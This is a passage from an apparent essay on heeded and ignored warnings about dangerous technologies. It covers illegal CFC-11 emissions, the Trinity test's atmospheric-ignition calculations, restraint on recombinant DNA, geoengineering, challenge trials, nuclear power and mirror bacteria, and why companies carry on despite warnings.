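These simulations model the chemistry fairly reliably, but they make the unrealistic assumption that nobody would ever have acted. Governments would surely have restricted CFCs at some point as the losses grew, and people would have spent less time in the sun. The estimates therefore show what CFCs could have done, but overstate what this treaty prevented. A more modest comparison uses chlorine levels that actually occurred. According to NOAA (2026), the US agency that monitors the atmosphere, Newman said that the 2026 Antarctic hole, which peaked at 10.5 million square miles, would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if the chemicals had still been at their 2000 peak.

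### The illegal CFC-11

The treaty's worst known violation involved CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam. Nearly all production should have ended by 2010. In May 2018, Stephen Montzka of NOAA and his colleagues reported that the concentration of CFC-11 in the air had been falling only half as fast since 2012 as before, which implied that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 metric tons, or 25 percent.

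Leaks from old refrigerators and buildings could not easily explain such a rise. The gap between concentrations in the Northern and Southern Hemispheres had widened, so the source was probably in the north. At a station in Hawaii, CFC-11 rose together with other industrial gases carried from East Asia. That summer the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, found Chinese foam manufacturers who admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheap.

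A second team then located much of the source using stations in South Korea and Japan. The stations recorded spikes of CFC-11 when the wind came from eastern China, and the researchers used weather models to trace the spikes to the places that had released the gas. In 2019 they reported that eastern China was emitting about 7,000 tons a year more than before, mainly from Shandong and Hebei provinces. That increase accounted for at least 40 to 60 percent of the global rise. China cracked down, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen most of the way back to their earlier level.

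Nobody has located the rest as confidently, because large parts of the world have no nearby station. In November 2026, the treaty's members discussed adding stations in the regions with the fewest but could not agree on the arrangements, according to the Ozone Secretariat.

### When the ozone layer will recover

The members have phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances, by the Secretariat's count, but recovery is slow because the gases already released last so long. *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* (2025), from the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), reports that these substances have declined in the Antarctic stratosphere by about a third since 2000, relative to levels before the ozone hole appeared. It also gives the recovery dates from the 2022 assessment by WMO and the United Nations Environment Programme. Under current policies,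 ozone should return to its 1980 level around 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The two organizations have published the executive summary of the 2026 assessment and plan to release the full report at the end of the year, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

The size of the hole in any one year is a poor guide to this trend. The 2025 hole was one of the weakest since the early 1990s, according to WMO (2026), but the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA attributed its size to an unusually strong ring of winds around Antarctica, which kept a large area of the stratosphere cold enough for the damaging clouds to form.

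A more lasting problem is that the treaty exempts chemicals that factories use as raw materials for other products, because negotiators assumed that only 0.5 percent would escape. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) reexamined that assumption in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that they found about 3.6 percent escapes, and that this use grew by 163 percent between 2000 and 2024. If emissions continue at current rates, they could delay recovery over the middle latitudes by 6 to 11 years, until about 2073. Even without the delay, recovery would come much later than the 2040 date in the 2022 assessment, so the two probably measure recovery differently.

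## The Trinity test: checking whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

Like the warning about CFCs, the warning that the first atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere was theoretical. Scientists had years to check the CFC warning against ozone measurements, but nobody could test the bomb warning on a small scale, and if it was right, the first explosion would kill everyone. The physicists of the Manhattan Project, the American program to build the bomb, concluded from calculations that a bomb could not ignite the air, and they exploded one in New Mexico on July 16, 1945.

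### Teller's question

In the summer of 1942, Robert Oppenheimer met with a group of perhaps eight physicists at Berkeley to work on bomb designs. They were already thinking about a hydrogen bomb, in which the heat from splitting heavy nuclei (fission) would make light nuclei fuse and release still more energy. Edward Teller asked whether the same heat might also make the nitrogen in the air fuse.

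In a 1991 interview transcribed in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Hans Bethe, who later headed the project's theoretical division, recalled what followed. Oppenheimer called atmospheric ignition "a terrible possibility" and went to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Bethe calculated whether two nitrogen nuclei could get close enough to react, and found it "incredibly unlikely". His result quickly convinced Teller, and then Oppenheimer when he returned. According to Ord's *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022), the danger had seemed real only because Teller's first assumptions exaggerated it.

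Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* dates the meeting with Compton to July 1943. The earlier date fits better because Oppenheimer was running his own laboratory at Los Alamos by mid-1943.

At Los Alamos, Teller gave the problem to Emil Konopinski, and the two apparently wrote an unpublished report on it in 1943. By July 1945 the question had become a joke. Bethe remembered that Enrico Fermi, who had built the first nuclear reactor, offered to take bets on it before the test to relieve the tension. When the flash came, it was brighter and longer than James Conant, one of the project's senior administrators, had expected, and for a moment he thought the atmosphere had ignited.

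### What it would take for air to burn

The burning that Teller had in mind was nuclear fusion rather than ordinary combustion. Nuclei are positively charged and repel each other, so two nitrogen nuclei can normally fuse only if they collide at enormous speed, which in a gas requires an extremely high temperature. Fusion releases energy, and if this heats the neighboring air enough, more nuclei fuse there.

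But a hot gas also loses energy. At these temperatures the electrons have come loose from their atoms, and they give off X-rays whenever a nucleus deflects them (bremsstrahlung, German for "braking radiation"). These X-rays pass through air so easily that they escape without heating the air next to the explosion. The reaction can therefore spread only if fusion produces energy faster than the electrons radiate it away.

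Physicists could compare those two rates without exploding anything, but they needed to know how often colliding nitrogen nuclei fuse, which nobody had measured.

### The calculation

Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in Los Alamos report LA-602 in August 1946. The report came 13 months after the test, so it may not match the earlier calculations at every step.

When the physicists did not know a number, they deliberately exaggerated the danger. They assumed that two nitrogen nuclei with enough energy would fuse every time they touched. This gave a cross section (the target area that one nucleus presents to another) of 2 barns, while later measurements suggest that the true value probably never exceeds 1 barn. They assumed that every fusion released 17.7 million electron volts (MeV), the energy of the most dangerous reaction they thought would be common. At first, they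 also assumed that all of this energy stayed where it was released.

They then divided the rate of energy loss by the rate of energy production to get a "safety factor". The reaction could spread only if this factor fell below 1. It was in the thousands at lower temperatures but fell quickly as the temperature rose, to a minimum of about 1.6 just above 10 MeV (about 116 billion degrees Celsius). Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes their conclusion that the losses "always overcompensate the gains".

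A safety factor of 1.6 is small when the risk is the end of the world, and Konopinski, Marvin and Teller called it disquieting. If the true cross section is half what they assumed, the factor at that temperature doubles to about 3.2.

Their second argument left a much larger safety margin. A bomb would have to heat a region large enough for the particles from each fusion to stop inside it, or their energy would escape. The most energetic of these particles, helium nuclei, would travel about 57 meters. Heating a sphere of air with that radius to 10 MeV would take all the energy from fissioning more than a million kilograms of uranium or plutonium. In practice, at most 1 percent of a fission bomb's energy could heat the air, so the bomb would have to fission more than 100 million kilograms, whereas the Trinity bomb fissioned between 1 and 2 kilograms.

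Bethe remembered Teller asking about a reaction in which two nitrogen nuclei become carbon and oxygen. This reaction needs a sphere of only about 7 meters, because those heavier nuclei stop sooner. That cuts the energy needed by a factor of about 500, but Trinity's energy was still more than 100,000 times too small. The reaction also releases less energy, so its safety factor is higher.

Konopinski and his colleagues also considered what would happen if a much larger bomb did start the reaction. X-rays escaping a large fireball bounce off fast electrons and carry away some of the electrons' energy, a version of Compton scattering. They calculated that this extra loss would become important once the reaction had spread about 100 meters, and would eventually put it out.

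"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" ends more cautiously than it begins. It leaves open a distant possibility that some more complex kind of burning could keep going. It also says that a reaction that died out within a few hundred meters might still cause a worldwide catastrophe through shock and radioactive contamination. It calls further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

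In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood of the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory published a fuller analysis in a physics journal. They concluded that neither the air nor the oceans could sustain such a reaction under any circumstances. Igniting the oceans would take a 20-million-megaton bomb and seawater with about twenty times its actual concentration of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen.

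### Compton's three in a million

According to the most famous version of this story, Compton would let the project continue only if the chance of disaster was below three in a million. Salisbury CND (2025), a campaign group's paper, quotes Compton's 1956 memoir, which says it would be better "to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. The paper also cites a later book by Ord, which quotes Compton's condition that the bombs must never be made without a "firm and reliable conclusion" that they could not explode the air or the sea. That condition is stricter than the three-in-a-million limit and doesn't specify a probability.

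The number comes from the novelist Pearl Buck, who interviewed Compton for *The American Weekly* in 1959. Nautilus reports her figure as a limit of three in a million, but Horgan reports that Compton had calculated odds of slightly less than one in three million, which is nine times smaller.

Bethe wrote in 1976 that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that there was "no chance whatever" of igniting the atmosphere. He was probably right about the three-in-a-million figure. LA-602 compares two rates of energy flow, and its safety factor of 1.6 can't be converted into a probability. To get one, the physicists would have had to estimate how likely they were to be wrong. The figure is therefore a poor guide to what anyone calculated in 1945, but it has inspired proposals that AI companies calculate a similar probability. It is also a less cautious limit than it sounds, because about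 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945 and a three-in-a-million chance of killing them all amounts to an average of about 7,000 deaths.

Bethe's claim that no chance remained is harder to accept as an account of what people thought in July 1945. Soon after the war, according to Time, he told a Senate committee that igniting the air or the sea seemed "extremely unlikely". His flat denials came decades later. In October 1945 Teller wrote to Fermi that there was "not the remotest possibility" of a hydrogen bomb igniting the atmosphere. He added that the risks had been greater at the first test, because the physicists' conclusions then rested on "longer extrapolations from known facts". Teller wanted to build the hydrogen bomb, so he had a motive to make it look safe compared with Trinity. But he wrote the letter just three months after the test, and it suggests that the physicists were very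 confident but not certain.

### Fermi's bets

Accounts of Fermi's bets have become more exaggerated over time. In one version, he offered odds on whether the bomb would destroy the whole world or only New Mexico. Bethe thought Fermi was joking, a view supported by the fact that nobody could collect on a bet that the world would end.

Jason Matheny, the director of CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, passed on a much more alarming version of the story. He wrote that, by one account, Fermi had put the chance of ignition as high as 10 percent, and physicists did not show it was impossible until after the test. The second claim probably comes from the date on LA-602. It conflicts with Bethe's memory of doing the calculation in 1942 and with Ord's history. A serious estimate of 10 percent would also be hard to reconcile with how everyone else behaved. Bethe, for example, said his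 only worry at the test was that a part he had helped design would fail.

### Was the warning heeded?

The essay *Security Mindset in the Manhattan Project* treats the episode as an admirable example of care during a wartime race, and compared with the other cases, it was. Teller's colleagues took his question seriously, told a superior at once, and had one of the best-qualified people in the world work on the answer. Konopinski then redid the calculation in more detail. Boeing, by contrast, did not repeat its failure analysis after making MCAS more powerful. The physicists also had an incentive that asbestos manufacturers lacked, since a mistake would have killed them along with everyone else.

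Ord also gives the scientists credit for checking, but he doubts that they checked well enough. Because of wartime secrecy, no outsider reviewed the calculations, so they got less external scrutiny than a typical academic paper. The scientists also wanted their country to have the bomb, which made them vulnerable to motivated thinking.

Secrecy limited scrutiny inside the project too. *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes how General Leslie Groves, the project's military head, restricted how much any one person could know. Bethe told Horgan that the idea still troubled Compton, the official who had received the warning, after the war. He said this was because Compton had never seen the calculations that answered it, either Bethe's own or Konopinski's better ones.

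The reason for hurrying had also changed. Bunk's *How do you end up nervously joking about maybe ending the world?* attributes the physicists' tolerance of risk to their fear that Hitler would get the bomb first, but notes that Germany surrendered before the test. Compton had weighed the danger against slavery under the Nazis. By July 1945, delaying the test for more checks could no longer have led to Nazi rule, though it might have prolonged the war with Japan.

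Ord's most basic objection is that one country, let alone a handful of its scientists, arguably had no right to decide for everyone else that the checking was thorough enough. Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, found no evidence that the scientists ever raised the matter with civilian leaders. Hitler at least heard about a similar worry. His armaments minister, Albert Speer, recalled that the physicist Werner Heisenberg could not promise that a fission reaction would stay under control. Speer also recalled that Hitler was "plainly not delighted" at the thought of the Earth becoming a glowing star.

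This objection holds even if the calculation was perfect. But the physicists could hardly have consulted the public in 1942 without revealing the bomb to Germany, and a German bomb would have carried the same risk of igniting the air. They had more freedom to involve others after Germany surrendered.

### Castle Bravo

Ord's evidence that the calculation could have been wrong is a later test, Castle Bravo, in which the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll on March 1, 1954. Scientists at Los Alamos had predicted a yield of 5 megatons, but the actual yield was 15 megatons, more than 1,000 times that of the Hiroshima bomb. The Future of Life Institute's *Experiment in Annihilation* cites a newspaper report from that April that put the forecast at 4 to 6 megatons and the yield at about 14.

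The bomb's fuel contained two forms of lithium. Its designers expected lithium-6 to contribute to the explosion and lithium-7 to do nothing, so they removed much of the lithium-7. But the neutrons in the explosion split the lithium-7 that remained, and it contributed more energy than the lithium-6. As a result, the explosion contaminated a much larger area than planned. Ord points out that the scientists had spent much longer on this prediction than on the ignition problem, and knew more about fusion by then.

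An error as large as Bravo's, a factor of three, would have eliminated the lowest safety factor in LA-602. But the comparison is also misleading, because Bravo's designers were trying to predict the yield accurately, whereas Konopinski and his colleagues had deliberately overstated the danger. Even if they had got the fusion rate wrong by a factor of three, Trinity could not have heated enough air to the temperature at which the error would have mattered.

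Bravo's designers had left out a reaction altogether, which is the more worrying resemblance. A safety factor gives little protection against a process that nobody has included in the calculation, and LA-602 left this kind of gap open when it mentioned a less simple kind of burning.

Ord thinks we should have demanded less than a 1 percent chance of a major error in the ignition calculation, and he doubts that the physicists could have met that standard. Suppose the chance of such an error had been 1 percent, and that, given an error, the chance of the air igniting had been 1 in 1,000. The overall chance of disaster would then have been 1 in 100,000, or ten in a million, more than three times Compton's supposed limit.

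The 1 in 1,000 figure is only an illustration. The true probability may have been much lower, because Trinity fell so far short of the energy needed to ignite the atmosphere that most mistakes in the calculation would not have changed its conclusion. Ord's argument is therefore a stronger reason to distrust any claim of three in a million than to think that Trinity was likely to end the world. The world's survival doesn't settle the matter either, because nobody would be alive to discuss the test if the atmosphere had ignited.

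Ord suggests two checks the project could have made without giving up secrecy. It could have appointed a "red team" to make the strongest case against going ahead, including the argument that even a small remaining chance of ignition was too great. It could also have asked a separate group of physicists to analyze the problem without seeing the first group's reasoning. Neither check would have had to delay the test, since three years passed between Teller's question and the explosion.

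## Technologies that warnings stopped or delayed

In the spring of 1939, before the Manhattan Project existed, the physicist Leo Szilard tried to keep dangerous knowledge from spreading. He asked colleagues to stop publishing on nuclear fission, though not to stop researching it. They refused because they wanted credit for their discoveries. He then suggested that journals accept fission papers, to record who had discovered what, but print them only when it seemed safe. Some journals agreed. According to *Issues in Science and Technology*, the Soviet physicist Igor Kurchatov noticed how few fission papers were appearing in *Physical Review*, took this as confirmation of how dangerous nuclear weapons could be, and pressed Moscow harder to take them seriously.

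Some attempts to hold back a technology itself worked better. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, collects cases that it calls resisted technological temptations. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* defines these as cases in which someone could expect to gain a lot from a technology but did not pursue it because of harms that would fall mainly on others. The definition excludes easier decisions, such as giving up a product that would have lost money or injured its own maker.

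The group found its cases by brainstorming and asking people for examples of restraint, so the cases cannot show how common restraint is. Jeffrey Heninger, one of its researchers, has studied three of the cases in detail: solar geoengineering, human challenge trials and nuclear power. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* also lists plausible cases that nobody there has investigated, including CFCs and airships. Some of those may have failed simply because they were unprofitable.

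### Recombinant DNA

By the early 1970s biologists could splice genes from one organism into another, a technique called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford and several colleagues worried that it might give disease-causing bacteria resistance to antibiotics or put cancer genes into harmless microbes. The experiments needed only benchtop equipment, and the laboratories were often in the middle of cities. In 1974 the group published a letter asking scientists to stop certain experiments until someone had assessed the risks, and most researchers did.

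This warning was as theoretical as the one about CFCs in the same year, since nobody had fallen ill, but it came from the people who would have done the experiments. In February 1975 they met with a larger group, nearly all life scientists, at the Asilomar conference center in California. The participants recommended extending the pause and proposed ways to assess risks and contain experiments. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) used these recommendations as the basis for its June 1976 guidelines for the researchers it funded.

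The NIH guidelines that followed Asilomar applied only to work the NIH funded, and the scientists' neighbors had not agreed to them. These limits weaken the common claim that Asilomar proves scientists can govern themselves. On the evening the NIH announced the guidelines, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT, held a public hearing on the research. A local review board then met twice a week through the autumn, knowing that the city might ban the work if the board could not agree on rules. In February 1977, the city passed an ordinance that went further than the NIH guidelines by requiring a biohazards committee and regular inspections.

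The restraint was short and delayed research only slightly. The NIH began relaxing its guidelines in 1978, as researchers found no sign of the feared hazards, and by the early 1980s it had exempted most experiments. Some projects had lost a year or two, and Cambridge became a center of the biotechnology industry. The fears were largely unfounded, but that does not make the pause a mistake, since Berg's group had asked only for time to check whether the hazards were real.

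### Solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering means cooling the Earth by reflecting sunlight back into space. In the most widely discussed version, aircraft would spray fine particles into the stratosphere. The geoengineering study in AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) puts the direct cost at $1 billion to $10 billion a year and the global benefit at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. The risks include shifts in rainfall and, with some particles, damage to the ozone layer. The study describes them as much smaller than the risks of unchecked warming, but most climate scientists oppose solar geoengineering.

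For decades scientists mostly avoided solar geoengineering, publishing one or two papers a year. In 2006 Paul Crutzen, who had shared a Nobel Prize with Molina and Rowland for work on ozone, broke the taboo with an article on the subject. By 2009 researchers were publishing more than 50 papers a year.

Outdoor geoengineering experiments have fared worse. In 2011 a British project called SPICE planned to pump a little water up a kilometer-long hose and spray it from a tethered balloon. Its funder postponed the launch because the team had not consulted the public enough, and the team called it off the next year. Harvard researchers hoped to release a small amount of mineral dust from a balloon to study how it behaved. In 2021 they planned a test flight without dust over northern Sweden, but environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents the region's indigenous people, objected.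 Harvard ended the project in 2024. Undark's *Geoengineering Could Alter Global Climate. Should It?* (2024) describes another experiment, in which a machine sprayed sea-salt mist to reflect sunlight, that a California city council shut down the same year.

In each of these cases, opponents only had to persuade a funder or a local authority, so no law against geoengineering was needed. Such limits restrain scientists who depend on grants and on the good opinion of their peers, but they do less to stop private companies. Make Sunsets, an American startup, has been releasing balloons filled with sulfur dioxide since 2022 and selling "cooling credits" for them. The amounts are far too small to affect the climate, but in April 2025 the Environmental Protection Agency demanded information about the launches. That October, Stardust Solutions, which is developing its own reflective particles, announced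 that it had raised $60 million.

Opponents also argue that geoengineering would give governments an excuse to keep burning fossil fuels, and that countries might fight over how much to cool the planet. Heninger doubts that these arguments explain why no large country has tried it, since governments often act in their own interest when international law is unclear. He thinks the lack of research matters more. Critics want to block experiments because nobody has shown that geoengineering is safe, but experiments might help show whether it is. Some safety questions would probably remain even if the experiments went ahead. A balloon flight could show how particles behave in the stratosphere, but probably not how years of spraying would change rainfall over India.

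### Human challenge trials

In a human challenge trial, researchers give volunteers a vaccine and then deliberately infect them. This takes about two months, while an ordinary trial must wait for enough of its thousands of participants to catch the disease naturally. AI Impacts' *vaccine challenge trials* (2023) traces the practice's ugly history. Between 1954 and 1971, researchers infected mentally disabled children at the Willowbrook School with hepatitis. Anger over Willowbrook and other abuses led Congress to pass the National Research Act of 1974, which created institutional review boards to judge whether research on people is ethical.

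The boards did not end challenge trials, and researchers carried out at least 60 between 1970 and 2018. In *Why I Chose to Get E. Coli* (2025), Josh Morrison, who campaigns for such trials, describes taking part in one. When COVID-19 arrived, 38,000 people from 166 countries volunteered for challenge trials, but the first COVID-19 trial of this kind began only after regulators had approved several vaccines by the usual route.

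Heninger estimated how many American lives an earlier vaccine would have saved. In one calculation, he assumed that each month by which the vaccine came earlier would have removed an average month of the pandemic. In the other, he compared deaths in the years before and after the vaccine became available.

| Vaccine arrives earlier by | Deaths avoided, if the pandemic ends earlier | Deaths avoided, from the before-and-after comparison |
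|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 90,000–110,000 | 20,000 |
| 6 months | 260,000–340,000 | 60,000 |

He thinks both methods give underestimates, partly because the vaccine arrived just after the worst months. But the first method rests on the assumption that the vaccine ended the pandemic, when COVID-19 killed another 430,000 Americans in the second year. Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials* reports a separate study that estimated the time saved at one to eight months and the benefit at 720,000 to 5.76 million years of life.

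The two-month scenario also assumes that researchers could have been ready to infect volunteers by July 2020. They would first have had to manufacture the virus to a controlled standard and find a dose that made people only mildly ill. By Heninger's own account, this preparation normally takes at least 12 to 18 months and would take eight at best. Scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, so eight months of preparation would have ended in September. A two-month trial would then have ended in November, the same month Pfizer's ordinary trial produced its results. A properly prepared challenge trial would therefore have saved little or no time on the first vaccines.

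The six-month scenario avoids the preparation by putting volunteers in a room with someone who has COVID-19. Heninger calls this very speculative, since manufacturers might not have been able to make doses any sooner and the public might have distrusted a vaccine that looked rushed. If this plan would have worked, caution did real harm, possibly an enormous amount. It is much harder to blame the review boards for the deaths counted in the two-month estimate.

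### Nuclear power

Italy voted against nuclear power in a referendum in 1987, the year after the Chernobyl disaster, and had closed its four reactors by 1990. In 2008, a government that wanted nuclear power claimed that giving it up had cost Italy more than €50 billion. In 2011, after the accident at Fukushima in Japan, 94 percent of voters rejected a plan to build new reactors. Italy still used nuclear power, however, and became one of Europe's largest users of electricity from its neighbors' reactors.

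Italy's restriction on nuclear power lasted almost four decades. On September 23, 2026, the Italian Senate gave final approval to a law that prepares for a return to nuclear power, according to the Los Angeles Times article *40 years after Chernobyl, Italy greenlights a return to nuclear energy* (2026). The law does not authorize any reactors, and the country still has no permanent storage site for its old nuclear waste.

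Germany got about a quarter of its electricity from nuclear power before the Fukushima accident. Protests against nuclear power went back to the 1970s, and a coalition that included the Green Party had planned a phase-out, which Angela Merkel's government then slowed. After the accident, about 250,000 people protested. Germany closed eight of its 17 reactors almost immediately and the last in April 2023.

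In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (2020), Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha used hourly data to predict how much each power plant would have produced if the reactors had stayed open. They found that coal plants and imports had replaced most of the lost electricity. They estimated that the phase-out cost Germany $12 billion a year, over 70 percent of it from air pollution that killed 1,100 more people a year (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives*). This implies that they valued each life at roughly $7.6 million. The version published in 2022 lowered the total to between €3 billion and €8 billion, still mostly from deaths. AI Impacts' nuclear power study put Germany's gain from less waste and a lower risk of accidents at $0.2 billion a year, far below even the low estimate of the cost.

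The United States never banned nuclear power, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept tightening its safety rules, sometimes while a plant was under construction. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. By 2023, the country had completed no reactor begun after 1978, apart from two units at the Vogtle plant in Georgia.

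Heninger assumes that under better rules nuclear electricity could cost $20 less per megawatt-hour than coal. Moving a fifth of American electricity, about 800 million megawatt-hours a year, from coal to nuclear would then save $16 billion a year. At 25 deaths per million megawatt-hours of coal power, it would also save about 20,000 lives a year. But between 2010 and 2022 gas replaced much of America's coal. Replacing gas with nuclear power would save about 2,000 lives a year and hardly any money.

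Poberejsky and Gex (2024) give a much higher estimate. They calculate that the United States could have avoided 2.3 million premature deaths if nuclear power had displaced fossil fuels instead of stalling after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. But construction costs had already been climbing steeply for years, so the accident can't explain the whole stall.

Fear of accidents caused part of the cost of new reactors, so it is hard to say whether Americans gave them up because of danger or cost. South Korea's reactors cost about a quarter as much to build as America's, which suggests American costs are not inevitable. But France embraced nuclear power and still had severe delays and cost overruns at its Flamanville 3 reactor, which ITIF's *Lessons From France's Nuclear Program* (2025) calls a financial disaster.

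Existing reactors are different because their owners have already paid for construction. American companies are now trying to reopen closed ones. According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials, the owner of Three Mile Island's undamaged reactor plans to spend $1.6 billion to restart it, after Microsoft agreed to buy its electricity for 20 years. Germany closed working reactors that were cheap to run, so its phase-out is a much clearer case of giving up something valuable because of danger.

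### Mirror bacteria

Many molecules in living things come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like gloves. Natural proteins use left-handed building blocks, and DNA uses right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would have all of these reversed. Nobody has made one, but some biologists had adopted it as a long-term goal.

In December 2024 an international group of scientists, including several who had hoped to create mirror bacteria, warned in *Science* against making them. The molecules of such bacteria would be mirror images of those in ordinary life. Immune systems recognize microbes largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to detect a mirror bacterium. The viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might also be unable to attack it. It would find less food it could use, but the group argued that a sufficiently robust one could still spread and cause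 lethal infections in people, animals and plants. They published a 299-page report on the evidence and estimated that the technology was "at least a decade away", according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*.

The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy responded quickly to the warning, saying they would not fund work aimed at creating mirror organisms, and a UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium, Ecoticias reports. The scientists behind the warning say in The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* that they believe nobody is now trying to make mirror bacteria.

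In July 2026 the US government stopped funding "dangerous gain-of-function research", which mostly means experiments that make a pathogen more harmful or help it spread. Wain-Hobson notes in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026) that a footnote in the policy includes the creation of mirror organisms. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026).

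The policy does not prohibit privately funded work, and prohibiting it would require a new law. As of September 2026, no government had passed a law against creating mirror life, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规引发科学界争议* (2026). Huxiu also quotes Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter oversight of risky research, as saying the policy could turn out too loose or too strict. The government had already suspended 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, and these remain on hold.

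This restraint has required little sacrifice so far, because nobody could have made a mirror bacterium yet. Most of the proposed limits would still allow work on individual mirror molecules, which are useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. The limits will be harder to keep if that work makes it possible to build a whole mirror cell. Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposes starting with an international code of conduct and voluntary commitments, and says that regulating the key enabling technologies needs more discussion.

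### Why the limits held, and who lost by them

In *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, Rick Korzekwa of AI Impacts drew general lessons from Heninger's three studies. He thinks social norms restrain people most when enforceable rules back them up. He argues that if Pfizer had defied the FDA and infected volunteers, it would have risked its standing in medicine and perhaps its existence, which would have been worse than a fine. He also thinks scientists have the most influence early, while a field is small enough for one prominent person to change it, as Crutzen did.

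Regulators have their own incentive to be cautious. Review boards get blamed for approving harmful trials but get little credit for approving useful ones, and few people notice the trials they refuse. Frances Kelsey became a national hero for holding up thalidomide, while hardly anyone could name an official who approved a good drug quickly. This incentive helps explain how regulators can refuse something worth billions of dollars, but it helps less once a product is in use, as Vioxx and the 737 MAX showed.

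Korzekwa's main doubt is whether anyone was really tempted. The total value of a technology matters less to a decision-maker than the share they could keep. AI Impacts' estimates of the two are far apart:

| Technology | Value forgone | Who might have gained |
|---|---|---|
| Solar geoengineering | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | A large country acting alone, on the order of $10 billion a year |
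| Nuclear power | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Mostly the public, through cleaner air |
| Challenge trials for COVID-19 vaccines | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives | A vaccine company, perhaps billions in profit |

Even the vaccine companies' gain is uncertain. Heninger thinks Pfizer or Moderna could have made billions more by finishing two months earlier, but Korzekwa points out that demand for vaccines wasn't changing that fast. The US government had also ordered hundreds of millions of doses in advance, so the companies might have sold about as many either way. A coastal city could protect itself with levees for the same money as geoengineering or less, and an oil company that tried geoengineering would risk a backlash for a marginal benefit.

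The German phase-out is the clearest sacrifice of the three, but the politicians who chose it were not the ones who suffered from it. In a 2015 survey, more than 81 percent of Germans supported the phase-out, so keeping the reactors open might well have lost those politicians votes. Holding back a technology can also harm third parties, in this case the people who died from the extra coal smoke. They could not have traced their illnesses to the decision, and they are as hard to identify as the victims of leaded gasoline.

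## Why companies and agencies went ahead

In most of the main cases, the people who went ahead with a dangerous product did not bear the consequences of that decision. The same was true of the politicians who closed Germany's reactors. In *Why did business not react with precaution to early warnings?*, Le Menestrel and Rode reviewed histories from both *Late lessons* volumes and found that in almost every case the company expected to profit by carrying on. They also blame scientific uncertainty that companies could exploit, gaps in regulation, and psychological and cultural barriers to admitting a conflict of values. Their review does not cover thalidomide, Vioxx, OxyContin, the 737 MAX or Trinity, so those cases partly test their explanation.

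### Profit, and who pays for the harm

When a company receives a warning, it compares the cost of acting with the cost of carrying on. Acting reduces sales immediately, while harm to other people counts only if it might lead to a lawsuit, new regulation or lost customers. If none of these seems likely, carrying on is more profitable, however good the warning is. Turner Brothers, for example, paid £1 a week to some widows of men who died of asbestos disease, so the disease hardly affected its profits.

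Fear of a bad reputation rarely stops companies from going ahead, because most customers have not heard the warning and influencing public opinion can be cheaper than changing the product. Industries have taken warnings more seriously when the hazard threatened them. French oyster farmers, for example, supported restrictions on tributyltin, an ingredient in ship paint, because they feared it would harm their oysters.

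*Social Irresponsibility in Management* (Armstrong, 1977) used role-play to see how ordinary people would choose. Groups of management students and working managers acted as the board of Upjohn, a real American drug company. According to their briefing, the company's antibiotic Panalba caused 14 to 22 unnecessary deaths a year, while competitors sold safer drugs that worked as well and cost the same. The FDA planned to ban Panalba. Each board had 45 minutes to choose among five options, from an immediate recall to fighting the ban in court and through political pressure.

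In Armstrong's role-playing experiment, none of the 57 control groups acting as Upjohn's board recalled the drug Panalba, and 79 percent fought the ban on it, as Upjohn itself had done. When Armstrong described that decision to 71 other people, 97 percent called it irresponsible and 2 percent said they would have made it.

Some boards also saw estimates of the losses to different groups. Fighting the ban would cost shareholders $4 million, compared with $20 million for a recall, but deaths and illnesses would cost customers $33.8 million. Seeing the customers' losses made no significant difference on its own. But Armstrong also told some boards that company policy was to consider customers and employees as well as shareholders, and on other boards he included members who represented those groups. All 116 of these boards saw the estimates, and only 22 percent fought the ban.

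The briefing favored the drug in some ways. Three of the seven directors started out sympathetic to it, and the president's instructions included a lawyer's plan for delaying the ban. But the policy statement lowered the share to 23 percent even with the same seven directors, so their sympathies cannot explain the whole result. People seem to have acted more on what they thought their job required than on their private morals.

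### Rivals and deadlines

Safety checks take time, and a company with competitors can lose sales to them during the delay. Boeing was in a hurry to compete with the A320neo, and any warning that called for a redesign or more pilot training threatened its schedule and its Southwest contract. Merrell wanted thalidomide on sale by Christmas, and Purdue needed a successor to MS Contin before its patents expired.

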